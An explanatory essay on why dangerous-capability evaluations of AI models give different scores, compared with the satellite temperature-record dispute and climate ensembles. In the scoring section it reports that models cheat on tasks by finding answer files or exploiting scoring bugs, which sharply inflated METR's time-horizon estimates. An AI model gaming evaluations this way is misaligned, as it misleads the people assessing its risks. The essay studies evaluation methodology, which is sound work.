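# When Evaluators Disagree About What a Dangerous AI Model Can Do

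## How a dangerous-capability score is produced

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or doing AI research without people. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model. Government institutes and independent groups run their own, often on the same model, and the results inform decisions about what safeguards the model needs. Those results can differ widely, even within one organisation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured in the hours a human would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

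Both figures are arithmetically correct. A score depends on both the model and the evaluation pipeline, which is everything between the model and the published number: the version tested, the tasks, the software around the model, the computing budget, the scoring rule and the statistics. Competent people make each of these choices differently.

### From checkpoint to threshold

An evaluator must first choose which version of a model to test. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions saved at different times, and an early checkpoint may be weaker than the one released to the public. Developers also add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its output. With the safeguards on, a refusal looks like a failure, so the test partly measures the safeguards. Evaluators who want to know what an attacker could get from the model after defeating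 the safeguards ask for a version without them, while evaluators interested in ordinary users test the released product. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, recommends testing both versions. It also notes that in two tests of one OpenAI model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without, perhaps because removing safeguards slightly damages a model.

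Evaluators then choose the tasks. Some are multiple-choice questions, while in others the model works as an agent, typing commands for hours to get into a simulated network. Format alone can change a score, since a list of options narrows the possible answers and may give away the right one. Evaluators also disagree about whether to use public tasks. These allow comparison with other people's results, but a model may have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination. Private tasks avoid that, but outsiders cannot inspect them. Any set of tasks also eventually becomes too easy to separate strong models, which is called saturation. The longest hacking task in one suite from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) would take a person 12 hours, and two models from 2026 succeeded nearly every time on the suite's longest tasks. A different design measures the model's uplift, which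 is the difference in performance between people who have its help and people who have only, say, a search engine.

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, the evaluator wraps it in a scaffold (also called a harness), software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and repeats. Small features of this software can affect whether the model finishes a long task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 does better on simulated network attacks when the scaffold condenses earlier work to keep the important parts in the model's limited working memory. The playbook says that whether to give every model the same scaffold or the one that suits it best depends on the claim being made. A comparison between models needs a shared setup, or a few fixed ones, whereas a claim about the most a model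 can do needs the strongest setup a capable user might build.

Building that setup is part of elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance. Too little effort can understate what the model can do, while too much effort on the same tasks can produce prompts that work only on those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, addresses the second problem in its guidance, *Best Practice*. As a starting point, it recommends tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and reporting results only on others that nobody looked at while tuning, a method familiar from statistics.

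Every attempt costs money, so the evaluator caps it, often in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a person would need: thousands for a minute's work, millions for an hour's, billions for a week's. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed one of AISI's simulated attacks on a corporate network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI has also published results with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep them comparable with one another. An evaluator who cares more about the most a model can do would raise the cap until the score stopped rising. In some fields that happens early. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled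 off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has just written.

Next, someone has to decide which attempts succeeded. A program can check whether an agent found a secret string planted on a server. A written laboratory protocol needs an expert or another language model to grade it, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that such models favour others from their own family. Cheating is harder to deal with. An agent may find the answer file or exploit a bug in the scoring program, and get credit without doing the task. OpenAI reports that when METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then struck out the successes that came from cheating, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Evaluators can count a cheat as a failure, throw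 the attempt away or let it stand. Each option has some merit, including the last, since exploiting a bug is itself a capability.

### Turning attempts into one number

By now the evaluator has a table of successes and failures and must boil it down. One common summary is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose the model solves a certain task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

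pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 49% with three attempts, 67% with five, and about 93% (1 − 0.8^12) with twelve. Two evaluators could therefore observe identical behavior and publish different scores, 20% if they report pass@1 and 93% if they report pass@12.

GPT-5.5 had a success rate of this size on AISI's corporate network attack, which it completed in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The right summary depends on the use. A firm that wants a model to do its security testing unattended should look at pass@1. For an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed and can tell when an attempt has worked, the relevant measure is pass@12 or the average cost per success, which at a 20% success rate is the cost of five attempts. OpenAI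 recommends reporting the cost per success.

The formula has traps. Nobody knows p exactly, and putting the observed success rate in its place gives answers that are too low on average, as Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The reason is that the curve flattens as p rises, so an unlucky run of attempts pulls the result down further than an equally lucky run pushes it up. For p = 0.2 the true pass@2 is 36%, but estimates from five attempts average 32.8%. Chen and colleagues' correction is to make n attempts, with n at least k, count the c successes and compute

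1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n were all failures. The attempts still have to be separate draws from the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the practice of feeding the formula with the individual checks that one piece of code passed, as though each check were a fresh attempt.

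An average score over many tasks can also hide how much a model would gain from repeated attempts. Two models can both score 20% on a single attempt, one because it solves every task one time in five, and the other because it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. With twelve attempts at each task, the first model's score rises to 93%, while the second's stays at 20%.

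Some evaluators publish more than one summary of the same results. For a hacking test with 41 vulnerable software environments, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave both the best level each model reached in three trials and the average over all trials. Evaluators can also use different success thresholds. METR's time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, while AISI reports the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's horizon is therefore shorter for the same model on the same tasks.

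Finally, someone compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Evaluators differ on the burden of proof. One may wait for evidence that the model has the capability, while another may act unless there is evidence that it doesn't. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, OpenAI writes that it is "treating" the model as High capability in hacking and in biology and chemistry. That wording commits OpenAI to the safeguards but not to a precise measurement. For later models, OpenAI ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". The result is an upper bound only if nothing else in the pipeline held the model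 back, and according to OpenAI's own playbook, a score that is still rising with budget is a lower bound.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

One source of error in a score is statistical uncertainty, the spread expected if the same pipeline were run again on another sample of tasks or attempts. If a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, it might solve 36 or 45 of another 100 tasks of the same kind. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%.

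Now the team multiplies the token budget by ten, changes nothing else, and the model solves 55. Parametric uncertainty is the spread in scores from varying settings, such as the token budget, within one pipeline. The team can measure this spread if it is willing to pay for the extra runs.

A second, equally competent team writes its own tasks from real software flaws, builds its own scaffold, uses expert graders, and gets 70%. The spread among results from differently designed but defensible pipelines is called structural uncertainty, and you can't see it by running only one pipeline. The term comes from climate science, where it described differences among independent records of the same warming.

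More testing does not help with that last problem, and a little algebra shows why. Write each outcome as

result = θ + b + e

where θ is the capability that both teams want to measure, b is the shift that comes from one team's design, and e is luck. Luck differs from task to task, so it tends to cancel in an average; with four times as many tasks, the error from luck halves. (Repeated attempts at the same tasks cancel the luck of each run, but not the luck of having picked those tasks.) The shift b is the same every time, and averaging leaves it whole. If the first team ran 10,000 tasks and still got 40%, its confidence interval would shrink to about 39% to 41%. The second team's 70% would be as far away as before, and the narrower interval would make the first team look more certain than it had any right to be. Nor can the first team find b in its own data, because it has never seen a result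 without it.

In practice, error bars often cover only statistical uncertainty. AISI calculated the error bands for one set of hacking time horizons by resampling its tasks and runs 1,000 times, all at a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens moved the estimate for the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14, a shift that resampling at a fixed budget cannot reveal. Testing a range of budgets at AISI also cannot show what another institute would have found with other tasks.

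### Who runs the tests

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the best access. They can test any checkpoint, switch off any safeguard and read the model's reasoning in full. But they also sell the product, and a score above a threshold can mean delay and expense. McCaslin and colleagues add that companies write their safety reports on aggressive commercial schedules, which makes errors more likely even when nobody wants a particular result. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on outside testers that companies select. This is an overstatement, since governments also test models, but much of that testing depends on the developers' consent too.

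The two most important government bodies are AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, which is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 CAISI evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings, which few outsiders could arrange. Government testers have no model to sell, but they answer to governments. CAISI's duties include acting as the industry's main contact in Washington and tracking international competition in AI, which could influence its tests of Chinese models.

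CAISI's position has since weakened. The government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that it has no permanent leader, that it has stopped publishing its research, and that its staff report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That same month, however, it asked for public comment on draft guidance for uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it has not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

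Independent groups vary more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its own benchmarks, including one in which a model must recreate existing software from scratch. Much of its testing uses models already on sale, so it needs no special permission, but it sees little more than a paying customer would. Irregular, a security company with expertise in hacking, tests models for developers, who are its customers. It has also worked with the British institute, AISI, on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

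METR often gets access to models before release, but under conditions that limit its independence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

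## Satellite temperature records that disagreed about warming

Climate scientists arrived at the idea of structural uncertainty during a long dispute about how fast the lower atmosphere is warming. By the early 1990s, thermometers on land, ships and buoys showed that the Earth's surface had warmed over the previous decades, but the first analyses of satellite data showed little or no warming in the troposphere, roughly the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere. Greenhouse gases should warm both, and in the tropics they should warm the troposphere more. *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere* (2006), a government assessment of the dispute by the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, reports that some people therefore doubted that the surface warming was real, or that humans had caused it.

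The satellite figures came from John Christy and Roy Spencer at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), who had built the first record of this kind. Until 2005 their trend for the troposphere was 0.09°C per decade, against 0.17°C at the surface, according to *Satellites show no warming in the troposphere*, a page on Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics. Engineers had designed the instruments for weather forecasting, which requires far less stability than measuring a difference of under a tenth of a degree per decade.

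### From microwaves to a trend

A satellite measures air temperature from a distance. Oxygen emits microwaves, and emits more of them when it is warmer, so an instrument in orbit called a microwave sounder can pick up the signal and scientists can infer a temperature from its strength. The signal at each frequency comes from a thick layer of air. Remote Sensing Systems' *Upper Air Temperature* gives the measured quantity, called the brightness temperature, as a weighted average over height:

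T_B = ∫ W(z) T(z) dz + τ ε T_s

T(z) is the air temperature at height z, and W(z) is the weight of that height in the signal. The last term is the ground's small contribution, where T_s is the ground's temperature, ε is how strongly it emits, and τ is the share of that emission that gets through the air.

The weights matter because about a tenth of the signal in the main tropospheric channel comes from the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, which has been cooling. If the troposphere warms by 0.20°C per decade while the stratosphere cools by 0.30°C, the channel shows warming of 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.15°C per decade, which is a quarter less than the troposphere's actual warming.

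Christy and Spencer found a way to measure temperatures lower in the atmosphere. The early sounders swept from side to side and took 11 readings in each sweep, some nearly straight down and others at a slant. A slanted line of sight passes through more air, so its signal comes from higher up. Subtracting a suitable share of the slanted readings from the steeper ones leaves a signal that comes mostly from the lowest 8 kilometres, but it also magnifies errors in the individual readings.

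Measuring a temperature trend takes decades, longer than any single satellite lasts. The record kept by Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a research company in California, therefore combines data from 14 satellites and begins in late 1978. Three things can go wrong in building such a record.

Satellites lose height because the thin air in orbit slows them down. This changes the angle of their slanted readings more than that of their steep ones, and subtracting one set from the other turns the difference into a false cooling. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel of RSS showed that the Huntsville record had neglected this effect. Correcting for it raised the trend by about 0.12°C per decade. Christy and Spencer replied with two further corrections, for the time of day and the instrument's own temperature, which together largely cancelled the increase.

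The local time at which these satellites pass over a given place drifts over the years. A satellite whose pass drifts from two in the afternoon to six will record a cooling even if the climate has stayed the same. To remove this false cooling, a team has to know how air temperature normally changes between two and six.

Then there are the joins. Two satellites in orbit at the same time rarely give exactly the same temperature, so a team estimates the difference while both are working and subtracts it. If they overlap only briefly, the estimate may be wrong, and everything after the join sits too high or too low. A little algebra shows how much that can matter. Suppose the error is a step of size s, a fraction f of the way through a record that is L decades long. A straight line fitted to the record then has a slope that is wrong by

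6 s f (1 − f) / L

If a record runs from 1979 to 2004 and has a step of 0.1°C at the start of 1987, then f is about 0.31, L is 2.6, and the trend is off by 0.05°C per decade. One bad join could account for over half the difference between the Huntsville trend and the surface trend.

Averaging more readings does not remove this error. Chris Merchant, a climate scientist at the University of Reading who writes about satellite records of sea temperature, points out that errors in calibration and in the differences between instruments may look negligible in any one reading but matter most over long periods.

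### One archive, several answers

In 2003 Carl Mears, Schabel and Wentz of RSS published their own record of tropospheric temperatures, and a group at the University of Maryland soon produced another. All three teams started from identical data archived by NOAA, the US weather agency. Thorne, Parker and colleagues pointed out in *Uncertainties in Climate Trends* (2005) that any difference between the teams' trends therefore had to come from how they processed the data.

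The teams disagreed in particular about the time-of-day correction. RSS took the daily rise and fall of temperature from a climate model, while UAH estimated it from the satellite measurements themselves, as Seidel and Free described in a conference abstract. One way to estimate it from satellites is to compare the two ends of the instrument's sideways sweep. The local time is slightly later at one end, so the difference shows roughly how the air temperature changes with the hour. But a very slight tilt of the satellite also makes the two ends differ. RSS's approach avoids the tilt problem but depends on how accurately the model reproduces the daily cycle. Seidel and Free wanted a third estimate from observations independent of both, but none was available.

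The teams also joined the satellites' records differently. Much of the difference between the UAH and RSS trends in the main tropospheric channel arose in 1987 from a series of very short overlaps involving the satellite NOAA-9. With so few shared months, the calculated offset depended heavily on each team's method.

Weather balloons offered another way to check the satellite records, but their data had problems too. Balloons carry instruments called radiosondes, which measure the air directly and in fine vertical detail, and their usable record begins in the late 1950s. Balloon stations are sparse, especially over the oceans, and weather services have changed their instruments many times, often without recording the change. Sunlight also warmed the sensors on early radiosondes, so as the design improved, daytime readings became cooler and the atmosphere appeared to cool.

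Early balloon records and the early satellite record both showed little or no warming above the surface. Both had errors, which happened to be in the same direction. Because the two kinds of instrument have almost nothing in common, their agreement could easily have been mistaken for confirmation.

### The wrong sign

In September 2005 *Science* published three papers on the problem. In one, Mears and Wentz reported that UAH had applied its time-of-day correction for the lower troposphere in the wrong direction, according to the Swiss Academy of Sciences' *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*. If the drift adds a false trend d to the true one, leaving the correction out gives an error of d, but adding d instead of subtracting it gives an error of 2d.

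Christy and Spencer accepted the finding and corrected their record within months, which raised their trend from 0.09 to 0.12°C per decade. The same paper introduced RSS's first record of the lower troposphere, with a trend of 0.19°C per decade, so RSS had no earlier figure for that layer. Another of the three papers dealt with the errors in the balloon data.

The word "resolved" in the Swiss academy's title was premature, at least for the satellites. The two teams' trends differed by 0.10°C per decade before the correction and still differed by 0.07°C per decade after it. But every satellite record now showed clear warming, which changed the comparison with the surface.

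Members of both teams wrote the US assessment, which appeared in April 2006. Christy and Mears were lead authors for the executive summary. Mears also led the chapter on measurement error, and Spencer was one of its lead authors. According to the abstract, the discrepancy between surface and troposphere "no longer exists" because scientists had found and corrected errors in both the satellite and the balloon data.

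The findings inside the assessment are more cautious. Most records since 1979 showed the surface warming faster than the troposphere, but some showed the opposite, and the U.S. Climate Change Science Program concluded that it was unclear which was right. In the tropics, nearly all climate models showed the troposphere warming faster, while most observations did not. The program thought errors in the observations were the more likely explanation but left the question open.

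It also reversed some earlier expert advice. In 2000 the US National Research Council had judged that the surface warming was "undoubtedly real". It attributed most of the disparity to a real difference in how fast the two layers were warming, which it said had both natural and human causes. That was reasonable given the records available at the time, but some of the disparity turned out to come from a mistake in the data.

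### How choices can change the sign

*Uncertainties in Climate Trends*, the paper that set out the idea of structural uncertainty, came from this same period. Peter Thorne and David Parker of Britain's Met Office wrote it with Christy and Mears, from the rival teams. They claimed that the choice of dataset can even change whether the upper air appears to warm faster or more slowly than the surface. In the 2005 figures, for example, the surface was warming by 0.17°C per decade. The RSS record showed the troposphere warming 0.02°C per decade faster than the surface, while the corrected Huntsville record showed it warming 0.05°C per decade more slowly.

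They point out that no perfectly stable instrument has been in orbit since 1979, so scientists have had no standard for calibrating the others. Each team instead makes hundreds or thousands of separate adjustments, and each adjustment may leave a small error of unknown size and direction. These errors are extremely unlikely to cancel out exactly, so several teams can use physically sensible methods on the same raw data and get a range of answers.

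The paper contrasts this structural uncertainty with parametric uncertainty, which it defines broadly enough to include statistical uncertainty. Error estimates had traditionally covered only parametric uncertainty. Some researchers had tested variations of their own methods, but the authors thought this gave a limited picture because someone starting from scratch might do something quite different.

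Trends could differ substantially even within one method. Thorne and colleagues kept UAH's way of joining satellites and changed only which satellites to join, and they thought each option was reasonable. The trend in the main tropospheric channel varied by up to 0.08°C per decade, which is about as large as the gap between the UAH and RSS trends for the lower troposphere.

From this they concluded that climate science needed more datasets, even though the spread of published trends had grown as more teams joined in. They argued that the uncertainty had existed before the new datasets revealed it. Across many independent datasets, the biases that come from their designs should differ and behave more like random errors, so the spread between datasets gives some idea of how large the biases are. With a single dataset and no other information, they wrote, structural uncertainty "must, by definition,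 be infinite". They suggested using at least three independent datasets.

The satellite records were not fully independent. The teams used the same instruments, and RSS had adopted the Huntsville method of subtracting slanted readings. If every team overlooks the same problem, their results can agree and still all be wrong. The authors warned that the true uncertainty could be larger or smaller than the spread among the existing records. Three datasets can reveal a disagreement, but they are a very small sample for estimating the range of reasonable answers.

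Thorne and colleagues also ruled out keeping only the records that matched the climate models, because that would hide any mistakes in the models. Their example was the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists recognised several years late because automatic checks had thrown out the low readings. They preferred to use outside evidence at the weak points. Balloon data, for instance, might be too unreliable to establish a trend over 25 years but good enough to measure the offset between two satellites over a few months in 1987.

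They wanted a reference network of perhaps 50 stations, where several kinds of instrument would measure the same air at the same time. They expected it to do little to improve the existing records, but they predicted that without it, climate scientists would probably still be struggling with the same uncertainty in 20 years.

### What remains of the gap

Those 20 years have passed, and the satellite records still disagree. The best recent comparison is *Tropospheric Temperature* (Po-Chedley, Christy and colleagues, 2023), another paper that Christy and Mears co-wrote. It gives trends for the same years, 1979 to 2022.

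| Lower troposphere, °C per decade | Before the 2005 correction | After it | 1979–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAH | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| RSS | no record yet | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Gap | 0.10 (using RSS's first figure) | 0.07 | 0.08 |

A small part of the latest gap comes from the two teams measuring slightly different layers. UAH now combines three channels instead of subtracting slanted readings, and its layer sits a little higher. *Comments on the New RSS Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset* (Spencer, 2017) used balloon data to estimate that this difference changes the trend by 0.01°C per decade or less. Without it, the gap is about 0.07°C per decade, the same as in 2005.

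*UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026* (Spencer, 2026) reports a UAH trend of 0.16°C per decade for January 1979 to May 2026. Comparing it with RSS's 0.21°C would understate the gap, because only the UAH figure includes the exceptionally warm years since 2022. RSS's trend also changes with the end date. It was 0.184°C per decade through May 2017, according to Remote Sensing Systems' *FAQ about the V4.0 TLT Update*. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026), published in January 2026, still found large differences between the satellite records after the early 2000s, with RSS's warming close to that at the surface and UAH's considerably slower.

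That timing suggests the argument has moved on from NOAA-9. A step early in a record matters less as the record gets longer. By the formula above, the error of 0.1°C in 1987 that shifted the trend to 2004 by 0.05°C per decade would shift the trend to 2022 by only 0.02°C. If the joins of 1987 were the whole problem, the gap should have narrowed. (Both teams have also rewritten their methods since then, so this is a clue and no more.)

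A likelier cause is the handover around the turn of the century from the last of the old sounders, on NOAA-14, to the first of a new type, on NOAA-15. The two instruments overlapped for several years, during which NOAA-14 showed more warming. A team can trust either one or average the two, and relying on NOAA-14 gives a higher trend. The time-of-day correction also matters because NOAA-15 was drifting quickly. When RSS revised that correction in 2016, its record showed substantially more warming between 1999 and 2005. Spencer wrote in 2017 that he was not sure how much of the gap was due to the time of day.

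Other records do not settle the disagreement between UAH and RSS. The three balloon datasets in the 2023 comparison have trends of 0.17, 0.20 and 0.22°C per decade, which is closer to RSS. A third satellite record, from NOAA's STAR research centre, has a trend of 0.13°C per decade, the same as UAH's, although it starts two years later. But STAR's previous version had the highest trend of the three satellite groups, as Gavin (2023) noted in *A NOAA-STAR dataset is born…*, a post on the blog RealClimate. STAR then treated the newest instruments as the reference and adjusted the older ones to fit. For a deeper layer of the troposphere, this cut the global trend from 0.23 to 0.14°C per decade. The majority of satellite teams therefore switched from a higher trend to a lower one in 2023 because one team changed how it processed its data.

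### Errors and defensible choices

About 0.03°C of the original 0.10°C gap between UAH and RSS came from an error, and about 0.07°C came from choices that competent scientists could defend. The sign mistake was an error by the Huntsville team's own standards, because they had meant to remove the effect of the drift and had increased it. Once Mears and Wentz pointed this out, there was nothing left to argue about. Nobody has found a similar mistake behind the preference for NOAA-14 or NOAA-15, and each team still prefers its own method after reading the other's reasons.

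A choice that seems reasonable at first can later be recognized as an error. The Maryland group's first record had a trend of 0.24°C per decade in the main tropospheric channel, but it ignored the effect of the instrument's own temperature on its readings. UAH and RSS had both found that effect important. When the Maryland group allowed for it, the trend fell to 0.17°C per decade. Leaving it out may have looked like a reasonable simplification at first, but it would be hard to defend now. Some of the remaining 0.07°C may also turn out to be error.

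To an outsider, both kinds of disagreement look like two numbers that don't match. No one found the sign error until a second team worked through the same data independently.

The defensible part of the disagreement left scientists in an uncomfortable position. Thorne, McCarthy and Titchner (2007), in *What can we (not?!) say about historical temperature changes from Radiosonde records?*, described two options. Scientists could declare that "all datasets are equally likely", a phrase the three compared to *Animal Farm*, or dismiss some of the datasets with arguments that were "at best semi-quantitative". The first option treats careful and careless records alike, while the second tempts people to drop whichever record they find inconvenient. That temptation was obvious in the tropics, where the choice of dataset decided whether the climate models seemed to match the observations.

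They chose to automate the work. Building a balloon dataset by hand took about three years and, they wrote, drove the investigators half crazy. A program could produce a rougher one in a day, which made it practical to build many versions with different assumptions, such as whether to treat daytime and night-time launches separately. The first results spanned a range that included every existing dataset, and a fairly small number of decisions had a systematic effect on the answer.

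## How climate scientists compare and combine independent records

Climate scientists have since produced many versions of thermometer records too, and have found ways to check whether the spread among the versions indicates how large the real error is.

### Two hundred versions of one record

HadCRUT5, a record of the Earth's surface temperature since 1850, comes in 200 versions. The Met Office and the University of East Anglia build it from the readings of ships, buoys and about 8,000 weather stations on land. *An Updated Assessment of Near-Surface Temperature Change From 1850* (Morice, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) explains how the versions differ.

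Many of the old sea readings need a correction of uncertain size. Sailors used to haul up a bucket of water and put a thermometer in it, and the water cooled before they read the temperature. Later, many ships measured seawater in the engine room, where readings tend to be too warm. The surviving notes on who used which method are incomplete and sometimes wrong, so each version of HadCRUT5 uses a different set of plausible assumptions. For example, the mix of wooden and canvas buckets changes abruptly in the early twentieth century in some versions and gradually in others. On land, the versions use different corrections for growing cities, old thermometer shelters and unrecorded changes at stations. Large areas have no readings, and each version fills some of these gaps with a different random draw from a statistical model.

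To estimate a trend's uncertainty, a researcher can calculate the trend in each of 200 versions of the record and look at the spread. This method handles errors that last for decades well, because each version applies the same set of assumptions throughout the record. For example, a wrong assumption about the buckets used to collect seawater shifts thousands of temperature readings in the same direction.

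The 200 versions capture parametric uncertainty and much of the statistical uncertainty. But they all come from one team's method, and Morice and colleagues say of the sea temperatures that "structural uncertainty remains". The Met Office likewise says in *Major update to key global temperature data set* that the versions cover only "currently quantifiable uncertainties". Changing the data and method can shift the whole set. HadCRUT5 puts the years 2010 to 2018 at 1.07°C above the 1850 to 1900 average, 0.16°C more than the previous edition did, according to the Irish Times' *Enhancing key climate datasets and what it tells us about temperature targets*. Better corrections to sea temperatures and better coverage of the fast-warming Arctic both contributed to the increase.

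### Four kinds of ensemble

Climate scientists call a set of versions like this an ensemble. Zumwald, Knüsel and colleagues (2020) distinguish four kinds in *Understanding and assessing uncertainty of observational climate datasets for model evaluation*.

| Ensemble | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | The settings within one method | HadCRUT5's 200 versions |
| Structural | The method itself | Balloon records that different teams built |
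| Resampling | Which measurements go in | The Berkeley Earth surface record, recalculated with parts of the data left out |
| Property | How the dataset expresses its results | Warming since different reference periods, or on grids of different resolution |

Unlike other ensembles, property ensembles can have members that are all equally accurate. HadCRUT5 gives temperatures relative to the 1961 to 1990 average, partly because observations from those years are plentiful. Another 30-year period would be just as correct, but the choice can affect whether climate models appear to match the observations. Similarly, pass@1 and pass@12 can both be accurate, but the choice between them can affect how capable an AI model appears.

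The spread of a parametric ensemble can serve as a probability distribution if a team can say how likely each setting is. Zumwald and colleagues think this does not work in practice for structural ensembles, because nobody knows the full range of reasonable methods or how the existing ones sample it. If five records made with different methods show between 0.9 and 1.2°C of warming, they all support the conclusion that it has warmed by at least 0.9°C, but they do not establish a 95% chance that the true value lies in that range.

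Resampling can expose a bias without correcting it. If a team recalculates a trend from rural stations alone and gets a lower number, it has learned that urban stations raise the trend, but it still has to decide how to handle them. An ensemble also can't reveal an error that nobody has thought of, because scientists can vary only the choices they know they are making.

### Tests with planted errors

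A large spread among versions of a method may mean that the method is unreliable, but the versions may also agree closely only because they all make the same mistake. Measuring how close a method gets to the truth requires running it on data for which the truth is known.

Corrections to weather station records are a good candidate for such a test, because they can be as large as the climate trend itself. *Building trust in climate science* (Chandler, Thorne and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Reno, Nevada, where recorded night-time temperatures dropped abruptly at the end of the 1930s, when the station moved from a city-centre rooftop to a rural airport. They climbed from about 1975, probably in part because the city had grown out towards the airport.

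NOAA corrects for such changes with a program that compares each station with its neighbours. If a station suddenly becomes cooler than many of its neighbours and stays cooler, the program treats the step as an artefact, estimates its size from the neighbours and removes it. Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012) tested the program in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*. They identified 17 judgement calls in its design, such as how many neighbours to use and how strong the evidence of a step must be, and created 100 variants by randomly combining reasonable settings.

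The test data were temperatures from climate models at the locations of real US stations, with local noise added. Seven of the eight datasets also contained planted errors. The eighth had none, to test whether the program would make good data worse. Thorne designed the errors. Williams and Menne, who had developed the program, did not learn what the errors were until all 100 variants of it had run, so they could not tune it to fit them.

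No variant noticeably changed the national trend in the error-free data. In a harder case, Thorne added false warming to most stations within a few years of each other, much as a real thermometer change had affected most of the network in the 1980s. Every variant moved the national trend towards its true value. The best, including the version NOAA uses, removed more than 95% of the error.

The program did worse when Thorne planted many small errors, about one per station per decade and mostly in one direction. Small steps are hard to tell from noise, and neighbouring stations had similar errors. Every variant still moved the trend in the right direction, but by too little. The type of planted error mattered more than the underlying climate, which is a problem because the type of error in real records is unknown.

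The tests also showed the likely direction of the remaining error. When the errors leaned in one direction, the program generally corrected too little and rarely too much. In the real US data for 1979 to 2010, uncorrected daily maximum temperatures rose by 0.11°C per decade. The 100 variants gave trends from 0.15 to 0.30°C, with a median of 0.24°C. The spread alone was not enough to establish the direction of the remaining error, but with the test results, Williams and colleagues concluded that the true trend was very likely higher than the raw data implied and that NOAA's own corrected figure was probably still too low.

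Some variants also did consistently worse than others, whatever errors were planted, which is a reason not to treat all members of an ensemble as equally likely.

A test like this covers only the errors its designer imagines. All the errors Thorne used were sudden steps, so the tests provide little evidence about slow changes like the growth of Reno. The tests also covered only one program. Menne, Williams and Thorne called the spread among the 100 variants structural uncertainty in a 2011 conference abstract, *Assessing structural uncertainty in the U.S. Historical Climatology Version 2*. In 2012 they called it parametric, which fits better because the variants share one basic design.

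To compare different designs, several teams have to take the same test. The International Surface Temperature Initiative, which grew out of a meeting of 80 experts in Exeter in 2010, was intended partly to provide one. Ten months before the meeting, someone had published about 1,000 emails from the University of East Anglia's climate researchers without permission. Reviews cleared the researchers of malpractice in handling data but called for more openness. According to Chandler and colleagues, the initiative set out to collect the world's station readings in one open databank, invite independent teams to build datasets from it, and assess the results against common benchmarks.

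Sea temperatures show why both the common data and the common test are useful. *Comparisons of Reconstructions*, a section of a review of sea-temperature records, describes a comparison of seven datasets. Their global averages differed by around 0.1 to 0.2°C even in the modern period. The reasons were not completely clear, because each team started from slightly different observations and also processed them differently.

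### Buoys against ships

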